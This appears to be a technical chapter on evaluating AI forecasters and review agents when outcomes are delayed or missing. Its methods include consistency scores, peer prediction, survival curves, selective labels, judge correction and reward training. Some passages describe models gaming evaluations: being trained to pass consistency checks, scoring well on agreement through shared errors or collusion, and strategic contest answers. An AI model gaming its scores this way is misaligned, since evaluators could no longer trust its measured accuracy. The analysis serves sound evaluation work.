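Suppose the system's answers are 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.20 for both and 0.70 for at least one. The first two add up to 0.70 and the last two to 0.90. These sums should be equal, so at least one forecast is wrong. If the system bought and sold bets paying \$1 at these prices, a trader could buy the bets on A and B for \$0.70 and sell it the other two for \$0.90. The payouts would cancel in every row of the table, so the trader would gain \$0.20.

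Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score. At fixed prices the trader could repeat the bet forever, so they imagine a market where prices move as she trades. For a statement that turns out true, she earns the logarithm of the new price divided by the old one. For a false statement, she earns the same with both prices subtracted from 1. The score is the largest profit she can guarantee:

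$$V = \max_{p}\,\min_{\omega}\,\sum_{i} \ln\frac{p_i(\omega)}{f_i(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible combination of outcomes, $f_i(\omega)$ is the probability the system gave to statement $i$'s outcome in that combination, and $p_i(\omega)$ is the probability of that same outcome at the trader's new prices. In the example, her best new prices are about 0.35, 0.46, 0.16 and 0.65, which satisfy the rule, and she makes about 0.024 in every case.

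Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so these forecasts fail. If the system had given 0.60 for "at least one", the gap would have been 0.10 and the score about 0.006, which would pass. Some tolerance is necessary because a model rarely gives exactly the same probability twice.

The score is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, which is useful for rare events such as outages. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 miss that total by 0.10 and score about 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 miss it by the same amount but score about 0.057.

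### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. The test used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 model-written questions based on news articles, all with known answers from mid-2024. They ran ten consistency checks on related questions and correlated the forecasters' violations with their Brier scores. A high positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

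| Check | Forecasting platforms | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule derived above barely tracked accuracy, while the one about conditional probabilities tracked it closely. This may be because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

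The 0.92 is the best of ten results from a small set of forecasters, so a new test would probably give a lower figure. Better models may also be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets, not far below the correlations for the combined checks.

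Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved its results on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. If a developer trained a model to pass the checks, any link between passing them and being accurate could therefore disappear.

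Most of the later models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two of the checks. One of these tested, for example, whether a model gave bitcoin a higher chance of ending 2026 above \$220,000 than above \$200,000, which can't be right because any price above \$220,000 is also above \$200,000. A check that nearly every model passes no longer helps an evaluator choose between models.

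Stronger systems still give contradictory answers to related questions asked separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. They generated related questions for each one and compared several ways of reconciling the answers.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Contradictions removed |
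|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training it | +4.0% | All |
| Averaging ten runs on each question | −6.6% | About half |
| Training a model to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | More than 80% |

Two of the methods produced perfectly consistent forecasts, yet one improved accuracy slightly and the other made it worse. The trained model did best, but Yuan and colleagues had trained it partly on questions with known outcomes. It also relied heavily on the forecaster's written reasoning, and the improvement shrank to 2.7% when that reasoning was removed.

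A contradiction proves that something is wrong, so the payments company can use these checks to find forecasts that need rechecking. Passing is weaker evidence, because an uninformative forecast of 2% for every change can pass every check if the agent does the arithmetic for combinations correctly.

### Paying judges to predict one another

When a question has no outcome, an evaluator can instead reward judges for matching other judges. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters more the closer they come to the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, and can't communicate with it, her best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

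Suppose the company asks two groups of engineers how likely one of the rejected changes was to cause an outage, and the second group's median is 0.30. An engineer in the first group who said 0.25 gets a penalty of (0.25 − 0.30)² = 0.0025, and one who said 0.60 gets a penalty of 0.09. But the second engineer may have known about a fault that nobody else had noticed. If she expects the others to miss it, she does better by saying 0.30 and keeping the fault to herself. The method can therefore discourage people from reporting exactly the information the company most needs. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.)

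*Peer prediction* is the general name for rules that reward people's reports by comparing them with other people's reports. The simplest rule pays two judges whenever they agree, but if most changes are safe, they can earn nearly the full amount by marking everything "safe". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

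$$\text{score} = P(\text{same mark on the same change}) - P(\text{same mark on two different changes})$$

The table applies the rule to four pairs of judges who mark changes as "safe" or "dangerous".

| Pair of judges | Agreement on the same change | Agreement on different changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully, and each flags 10% | 92% | 82% | 0.10 |
| One flags 10%, the other marks everything "safe" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
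| Two copies of one model give identical marks and flag 10% | 100% | 82% | 0.18 |
| Both have agreed to flag every even-numbered change | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The chance that the careful pair gives two different changes the same mark is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The rule correctly gives a score of zero to the judge who marks everything "safe". But the two copies score higher than the careful pair even if all their flags are wrong, and the pair that ignores the code scores highest.

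Models can get such a score without conspiring. If two models learned from the same data to distrust long changes, they will agree on those changes whether or not they are dangerous. Honest people can have the same problem. If no engineer at the company thinks to look for expiring certificates, both groups will give low probabilities to a change that contains one, and the close match will look like confirmation.

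The evaluator can reduce these risks by having the judges work independently, using both people and models from different developers, and including old changes whose outcomes she knows. The old changes help only if the judges don't recognise them. Because those changes were all approved, they can't show whether the judges are right about rejected changes, which may differ in ways that matter.

### What a report can call these grades

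This kind of grade should be named after the comparison that produced it. The figures in the example wordings below are illustrative, except for the TASTE result.

| Signal | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Expert preference | "The model chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of 92 selected pairs." |
| Agreement among judges | "Two model judges from different developers gave the same mark to 92% of the reviews." |
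| Consistency | "18% of the agent's sets of related forecasts broke the rule by more than the threshold." |
| Reciprocal scoring | "Two separate groups of engineers gave median probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35." |

Baig and colleagues call the first of these figures "accuracy", which is reasonable inside a benchmark where readers know what the answer key is. Elsewhere, the word suggests that somebody has found out which proposal led to better research. "Failure rate" and "calibration" mislead for the same reason unless the evaluator has compared the grades with outcomes. With enough outcomes, she can also correct a judge's scores.

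The report should also state how many cases the evaluator left out because the judges disagreed or lacked confidence. In the payments company's report, more judges could make the 20 opinions about rejected changes more credible, but the company should still list them as "rejections the judge disputed".

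## Estimating a failure rate when only some outcomes have arrived

The payments company will often have to report on its agent while most of the approved changes are still within their 180-day window. Scoring only the cases that have resolved makes the agent look much worse than it is, because failures resolve sooner than successes.

Suppose the agent's 800 approved changes go live in eight batches of 100, one every 30 days, and the company scores the agent on the day the eighth batch goes live. Each batch eventually causes 10 outages, with 4 in the first 30 days, 2 in the next 30, and 1 in each of the four 30-day periods after that. (All the company's numbers in this section are illustrative.) The two oldest batches have been live for at least 180 days, so all 200 of their changes have resolved, 20 of them as outages. The six newer batches have caused 34 outages so far. Their other 566 changes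 are *censored cases*, which are cases whose outcomes haven't arrived when the company computes the score.

The true failure rate is 10%. Of the 234 resolved cases, 54 are outages, which gives a rate of 23%. If the company instead counts every open case as a success, it gets 54 out of 800, or 6.8%.

The same bias distorts the Brier score in favor of agents that overstate risk. An agent that gives every change a 0.10 probability of an outage is exactly right on average, and will score 0.090 once all 800 outcomes are in. An agent that always says 0.25 will score 0.113, which is worse. On the 234 resolved cases, however, the first agent scores 0.195 and the second scores 0.178, so the company would prefer the less accurate agent.

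Two equally good agents will also get different scores if one started later, because the newer agent has had less time to collect successes. The bias is reversed for tasks where successes arrive first. For example, a sales agent's successful deals close within weeks, while customers who will never buy may not reply.

### Scoring complete batches

The simplest remedy, as in the backtest, is to score only *cohorts* (groups of changes that went live in the same period) in which every change has had its full 180 days. The company selects cohorts by the date they went live, regardless of how they turned out.

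Here that leaves the two oldest batches, with 20 outages in 200 changes. The estimate is 10.0%, and its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The company has thrown away three-quarters of its cases to get this number, and the number describes decisions the agent made at least six months ago.

### Using the outages that came early

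A *survival curve* also uses the newer batches. The company splits the 180 days into periods. For each period, it takes only the batches old enough to have completed it and counts how many of their changes had not caused an outage before the period began, and how many of those caused one during it.

| Days after going live | Changes without an outage at the start | Outages in the period | Weight per outage | Weighted outages |
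|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 700 | 28 | 8/7 | 32 |
| 31–60 | 576 | 12 | 8/6 | 16 |
| 61–90 | 470 | 5 | 8/5 | 8 |
| 91–120 | 372 | 4 | 8/4 | 8 |
| 121–150 | 276 | 3 | 8/3 | 8 |
| 151–180 | 182 | 2 | 8/2 | 8 |

The share of changes that get through all 180 days is the product of the shares that get through each period:

$$S(180) = \prod_{j}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of changes at the start of period $j$ and $d_j$ is the number of outages in it. With these figures, $S(180)$ is 0.90, so the failure rate is again 10%. This is a coarse version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard survival curve in medical research. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the complete batches, because it uses all 54 outages instead of 20.

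The last two columns of the table reach the same answer by weighting. Each resolved case counts as one divided by the chance that it would have resolved by the scoring date:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{resolved}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of approved changes, $Y_i$ is 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that change $i$ has been resolved. An outage on day 20 is visible in seven of the eight batches, so it has a weight of 8/7, while one on day 170 is visible in only two and has a weight of 4. The weighted outages add up to 80, which is 10% of the 800 changes.

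Weighting can also correct other scores. A change with no outage resolves only at day 180, so each of the 180 clean changes also counts four times. With these weights, the Brier scores return to 0.090 for the honest agent and 0.113 for the other, where lower is better.

Both methods assume that the newer batches will behave as the older ones did. The estimate for the last 30 days is based on two outages in the two oldest batches. If a later version of the agent approves more changes with slow faults, the curve won't show it until those faults appear.

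The company shouldn't treat a change as censored if engineers remove it before day 180 without an outage. That would assume removed changes were as risky as the ones left in place, but engineers tend to remove the changes that worry them. A removed change can no longer cause an outage, so it counts as a success under the company's rule. The company may want to list these cases separately, since the engineers may have prevented an outage by removing the change.

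### Rejected changes and selective labels

Weighting can't help with the 200 changes that the agent rejected, because their chance of resolving is zero and the formula would divide by it. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes exist only for cases where someone made a certain decision.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him, so a researcher using court records can test a prediction formula only on people whom judges released. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect of having the disease, so a study of those patients may give a wrong estimate of how well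 a cheaper test works on everyone else. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty, which is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

Evaluators can estimate the missing outcomes of rejected changes from similar approved changes if two assumptions hold. The records must contain every reason for the decision that also affects the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of approval.

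Records of people's decisions are often incomplete. An engineer may have turned down a change because its author admitted over lunch that he hadn't tested it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to misleading evaluations. The company can keep better records for the AI agent by logging everything it saw. The second assumption is more likely to fail. If the agent always rejects changes that delete customer records, the company has no approved ones to compare them with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to reject never get an outcome.

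### Bounds on the total error

The company can still work out how bad the unseen errors could be. Suppose that all 800 approvals have resolved and 80 of them caused outages. A rejection is an error if the change would have been harmless, so among the 200 rejections there are between 0 and 200 errors. The total error rate therefore lies between

$$\frac{80 + 0}{1{,}000} = 8\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{80 + 200}{1{,}000} = 28\%$$

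These bounds hold regardless of why the agent rejected changes. More approvals wouldn't narrow the gap between them, which is the share of changes that the agent rejected.

The gap may matter less when measured in money. At the earlier costs of \$100,000 per outage and \$5,000 per change held back, the 80 outages cost \$8 million and the rejections add at most \$1 million. A company with those costs could reasonably decide not to investigate the rejections. For a company that loses customers whenever a feature is late, the rejections might cost more than the outages.

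To narrow the bounds, the company can let a few randomly chosen rejected changes go live. Suppose it picks 40 of the 200 and, after 180 days, 28 have caused no outage. That suggests about 140 of the 200 rejections were wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 115 to 165. The estimated total error rate is then about 22%, and the range shrinks from 8–28% to about 19–25%.

The test would also have caused 12 outages, costing \$1.2 million. The company could release the 40 changes to a small group of customers first, although some faults appear only under full traffic. It could also test rejected changes that look mild more often than those that look alarming, as long as it fixes each change's chance of selection beforehand and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. Some changes will be too dangerous to release at all. If there are 50 of them, at least 5 percentage points of the total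 error rate will remain unknown, whatever the company learns about the other 150.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, uses differences in leniency between judges, without requiring courts to release anyone extra. In the payments example, suppose two engineers had each reviewed 1,000 changes, assigned to them at random. The lenient one approved 900, of which 90 caused outages, and the strict one approved 800, of which 70 did. The agent then rejects the 100 changes it rates riskiest among the lenient engineer's 900 approvals. If 30 of those 100 had caused outages, the remaining 800 would include 60 that did, fewer than the strict engineer's 70 at the same approval rate.

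That comparison uses only observed outcomes. But it tests the agent only as an extra filter after the lenient engineer, so it can't show whether the agent would have been right to approve any of the 100 changes he rejected.

An evaluator who can neither experiment nor find lenient reviewers must rely on bounds or assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bounds on the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness when the decision-maker may have known more than the records contain, and gives a single estimate only under the two assumptions above.

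### Correcting a judge with resolved cases

The company also has the judge's grades for all 800 approved changes, each made on the day the agent finished its review. Those grades alone would give a precise but probably biased estimate of the failure rate, while the resolved cases alone give an unbiased but noisy one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains this tradeoff for human ratings. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sources. It uses the resolved cases to measure how far off the judge is, then corrects the judge's grades on the rest.

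The company has complete outcomes for its two oldest batches. This is how the judge did on them:

| | Outage | No outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the change | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Judge did not flag it | 12 | 174 | 186 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The judge flagged 36 of the 600 newer changes. The company treats all 600 as unresolved here, even the 34 that have already caused outages, because counting those early failures as resolved would bring back the bias described at the start of this section.

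Let $y$ be 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the judge flagged the change. There are $n = 200$ resolved and $N = 600$ unresolved changes. The plain correction takes the judge's rate on the unresolved changes and adds the amount by which the judge fell short on the resolved ones:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{plain}} = \bar{f}_{\text{unresolved}} + (\bar{y} - \bar{f})_{\text{resolved}} = \frac{36}{600} + \frac{20 - 14}{200} = 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09$$

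If the resolved changes are a random sample of all changes, this estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the judge is. For example, a judge who misses half of all outages misses them in both groups, and the second term adds the missed outages back to the estimate.

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, has one part from each term:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n} = \frac{0.0564}{600} + \frac{0.0891}{200} \approx 0.00054$$

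The standard error is therefore 2.3 points, which is worse than the 2.1 points the company gets by ignoring the judge. The judge made 18 mistakes on the resolved changes, almost as many as there were outages, so its error is about as hard to estimate as the outage rate. The noise in the flags adds further to the standard error.

The solution is to apply only part of the correction. Rearranging the plain formula shows that it starts from the resolved outage rate and subtracts the difference between the judge's flag rates in the two groups. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much of that difference to subtract:

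$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{resolved}} - \bar{f}_{\text{unresolved}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the plain correction. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(y,f)}{n} + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where the covariance $\text{Cov}(y,f)$ measures how much outages and flags go together. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight:

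$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

Of the resolved changes, 4% were flagged and caused an outage. If flags and outages were unrelated, the figure would have been 10% × 7% = 0.7%, so the covariance is 0.04 − 0.007 = 0.033. The variance of the flags is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. The best weight is 0.033 / (1.333 × 0.0651), or about 0.4.

The judge flagged 7% of the resolved changes and 6% of the unresolved ones, which suggests that the newer changes are slightly safer. The tuned estimate multiplies that one-point difference by about 0.4 and subtracts the result from the 10.0% failure rate among resolved changes, giving 9.6%.

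| Method | Estimated outage rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags alone, all 800 changes | 6.3% | 0.9 points |
| Resolved cases alone | 10.0% | 2.1 points |
| Plain correction | 9.0% | 2.3 points |
| Tuned correction | 9.6% | 2.0 points |
| Survival curve with the early outages | 10.0% | 1.4 points |

The judge's own figure has the smallest standard error but is the furthest from the truth. The survival curve does best here because early outages are real events, and this judge is a poor substitute for them. A survival curve can't be used when all the outcomes arrive at once, as with a competitor's July price list, so a corrected judge may be the evaluator's best option there. The formula can also use a prediction based on rollbacks, like the surrogate index, in place of the judge's grade.

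### How little a mediocre judge buys

With the tuned weight, the judge's grades on 600 changes reduced the standard error from 2.1 to 2.0 points. About 32 more resolved changes would have reduced it by the same amount.

The limit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's grades and the outcomes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that, even with unlimited grades from the judge, the resolved cases can do the work of at most

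$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. They also prove that no other unbiased method can beat this when grades and outcomes are both yes or no and the labelled cases are a random sample. The payments judge has a correlation of 0.43, so $\rho^2$ is 0.19 and the factor is 1.23. If the judge graded a million unresolved changes, the 200 resolved ones would still be worth only about 246.

The judge's rate of agreement with the outcomes would not have revealed this. The judge was correct on 182 of the 200 changes, or 91%. A judge that called every change safe would have been correct on 90% of them, but its grades would have been worthless because they never vary. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be useless for this purpose at any agreement rate from 50% up to just short of 100%.

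Their main result concerns judges that are no more accurate than the system they grade, which is common when developers test a new model. With yes-or-no grades, such a judge's $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so it can at best double the value of the labels. In the payments example, 20 of the agent's 200 resolved approvals were wrong. A judge that catches all 20 outages but also flags 20 harmless changes is wrong equally often. Even though it misses no outages, its $\rho^2$ is only 0.44 and its factor is 1.8.

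The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing. For example, a judge that can see a trace of the running software might be far more accurate than an agent that only reads the code.

### How much labelling these methods save

Most published results use people's ratings, rather than later events, as the labels. The arithmetic is the same, but the correction can only make a judge agree with the raters, who may be wrong about what will happen.

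Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. The best possible factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. These models are old now, but newer judges also grade newer models, so the theoretical limit still applies wherever the judge is no better than the model it grades.

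A more recent judge doesn't look much more useful on at least one task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same chatbot answer as a human rater in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If wins and mistakes were evenly balanced, that agreement rate would imply a correlation of 0.37, enough to reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 13%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six sets of machine translations in which every output had a human score. This let them hide most of the scores, estimate the difference between two translation systems, and check the estimate against the full set. The 95% intervals from one language-model judge alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95%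 of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

They also found that the usual significance test can give overconfident results when there are few labels. One reason is that the evaluator estimates the weight $\lambda$ from the same cases she uses to compute the standard error. With only 20 outages, the payments company should regard its 2.0 points as slightly too small.

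Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews an evaluator using an LLM judge needs to match the precision of $n^*$ human reviews alone. As the judge grades more cases, this number falls towards a minimum of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$. With $\rho^2 = 0.70$ and 2,000 judged cases, 65 human reviews plus the judge give the same precision as 200 without it. The table gives this minimum for the judges above.

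| Judge | $\rho^2$ | Labels needed to match 200, at best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on human preferences, if evenly balanced | 0.13 | 173 |
| The payments company's judge | 0.19 | 163 |
| The limit for a judge no better than the system it grades | 0.50 | 100 |
| Kim's worked example | 0.70 | 60 |

Kim's example shows that large savings are possible, but it assumes a correlation of 0.70. An evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate her own judge's correlation, and if the pilot overestimates it, she will collect too few labels.

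Predicted outcomes can sometimes replace real ones without changing the estimated rate much. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program to stop an AI agent's test run once success or failure looks nearly certain. On a set of coding tasks, it stopped about 35% of the runs and predicted their results with 95% accuracy, which changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The program had learned from many finished runs by other agents on the same tasks, a kind of data the payments company doesn't have. An evaluator who uses such a program could randomly choose a few of the runs it would stop, let them finish, and use their results to correct the predictions for the rest.

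### When the resolved cases are unlike the rest

All these savings assume that the resolved cases are representative. Suppose the payments company doesn't limit itself to complete batches and instead corrects the judge using all 234 resolved cases, which include 54 outages. If the judge had flagged 14 of the 34 early outages, the plain correction would give 15% and the tuned one about 19%. Both are above the true rate of 10% because the formula corrects the judge's bias but not a biased choice of cases.

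Complete batches can mislead too, because they are always the oldest. Suppose programmers start using a new software library after the second batch. The library raises the outage rate in the newer batches to 15%, but the judge doesn't detect its faults and still flags 36 of the 600 newer changes. The tuned estimate stays at 9.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 13.5%, while the actual rate over all 800 changes is 13.8%. Having the judge grade more of the new changes would narrow the interval but not correct the estimate.

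The problem is easier to avoid when labels are expensive rather than late. An evaluator who can afford 100 security audits can choose at random which cases to audit. She can even audit some kinds of case more often than others, provided she knows the chances, by using the formula that Kim recommends:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i - \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i} - 1\right)m_i\right]$$

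Here $M$ is the total number of cases, $\delta_i$ is 1 if she audited case $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability she set for auditing it, and $m_i$ is the outcome predicted from the judge's grade. An unaudited case contributes its prediction. An audited case contributes its prediction plus the judge's error times $1/\pi_i$, which accounts for similar cases she didn't audit. Because she set the probabilities herself, the estimate is sound even if the predictions are poor.

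She should review a larger share of cases where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human ratings well in one half of 1,000 cases ($\rho^2 = 0.8$) and badly in the other ($\rho^2 = 0.3$). The best plan uses 94 reviews, 33 from the easy half and 61 from the hard half. A plan that takes 150 from the easy half and 45 from the hard half needs more than twice as many reviews for the same precision. The best plan usually saves little over reviewing both halves at the same rate, and the largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

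The evaluator must also not use early results to choose which cases to label next, unless her method allows for it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind assumes that she chooses cases without regard to earlier results, although some newer methods relax this assumption.

The payments company can't choose which outcomes arrive first, because that depends on when each change went live. But it can compare the resolved and unresolved changes on everything it knew when they went live, such as their size, authors and the share written with AI. If small changes make up half of the old batches and a third of the new ones, it can estimate separate outage rates for small and large changes, then average them using the new proportions as weights.

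Seven of the eight new batches have completed their first 30 days, so the company can also check whether the judge catches about the same share of first-month outages in them as in the old batches. A sharp fall in that share would be a reason to stop using the correction. With only about four such outages per batch, the company would probably miss a moderate fall.

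## Ranking and training systems on delayed outcomes

So far, the payments company has used outcomes only to measure its agent. Developers can also compete for the best score or train the next version on the outcomes. Either practice may lead a system to do whatever raises the score, including things the evaluator never wanted.

### How a gambler wins a forecasting contest

Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by reporting honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues point out that aiming for the best average score conflicts with aiming to finish first in a ranking when many questions depend on the same event.

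Suppose two forecasters answer ten yes/no questions, each about whether the next government will adopt a particular policy. Party A has a 60% chance of winning the election. Each policy has a 90% chance of being adopted if A wins and a 10% chance if party B wins, so its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The calibrated forecaster gives 0.58 every time, while the gambler answers as if A had already won and gives 0.90. The table shows their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

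| | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gambler | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The gambler is clearly worse on average but gets the better score whenever at least eight policies go ahead, which happens about 56% of the time. If a second gambler bets on party B by forecasting 0.10 every time, the calibrated forecaster finishes first only about 5% of the time.

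People do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. It is unclear whether language models do the same, partly because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But even without a strategy, a model that is overconfident about party A would give the same answers as the gambler. With enough entrants, one will probably be overconfident in the right direction, so the leader's score is likely to overstate its skill.

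Adding questions about the same election doesn't make the gambler less likely to win. With 40 of them, the gambler beats the calibrated forecaster about 60% of the time. If the 40 questions are instead split into four groups of ten, and each group depends on a separate election with the same odds, the gambler wins about 20% of the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods and note that the forecast dates have to differ as well as the resolution dates. For example, questions asked in September 2024 about the spring and autumn of 2025 would all have depended on the same US presidential election.

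The evaluator should also calculate the uncertainty from the group scores rather than the individual questions. If the favourite wins three of the four elections, the gambler's typical group scores are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.73, which average 0.25 with a standard error of 0.16. The calibrated forecaster averages 0.22 with a standard error of 0.03. The payments company could group changes by quarter or by the software library they depend on.

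The choice of score also affects what developers try to improve. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of 100 questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. A company worried about rare outages should therefore rank forecasters separately on questions about outages.

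### Training on yesterday's forecasts

Developers can also use outcomes as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The difficulty is that the reward arrives long after the model has acted. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, deal with this by storing each run until its outcome is known:

1. At 20:00, the system gives an agent 500 yes/no questions that should resolve the next day. The agent searches the web and states a probability, four times per question.
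2. The system stores each run, including the searches, the results they returned and the final probability.
3. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes and fills in the rewards.
4. The system uses the completed runs to update the model.

The reward is the negative Brier score, so a probability of 0.8 for an event that happens receives −0.04. An invalid answer receives −1.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models this way for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The trained models also did better on question formats they weren't trained on, such as predicting a number, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

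This is good evidence that training on outcomes can work with a delay of one day. A delay of 180 days would be much harder to manage. At 500 questions a day, 90,000 questions would be awaiting outcomes when the first reward arrived, and that reward would reflect the behaviour of a six-month-old version of the agent.

Even with the short delay, about 36% of questions had no available answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If websites report events faster than they confirm that nothing happened, the agents will learn from too many "yes" outcomes. The same bias affects scores computed before every case has resolved. The agents could also read prediction markets, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up other people's forecasts.

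### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the result

A single outcome is a noisy reward. Suppose an event with a 70% chance of happening doesn't happen. A sound forecast of 0.70 gets a penalty of 0.49, while a careless forecast of 0.20 gets only 0.04.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao et al., 2026) therefore removes outcomes from the reward. Its agent researches a question in stages and writes structured notes after each one. A judge model that doesn't know the outcome grades every stage on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to 2 points, so a stage with 24 of the 30 points earns 0.8. A fabricated fact or another serious violation earns −1.

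They tested the method on a model with 35 billion parameters, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores. (The Polymarket figures for rubric training alone follow from the reported gap to the market.)

| Version of the model | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Rubric training alone, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
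| Rubric training alone, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Trained to take notes, no rubric | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Trained to take notes, then rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Trained to take notes, then rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price at the deadline | not reported | 0.134 |

The best version beat much larger models, including GPT-5.5, but not the market. The rubric's benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training, since PPO made the Polymarket score worse without the notes and better with them. All the Polymarket questions came from a single week, so a few shared events could have influenced the ranking.

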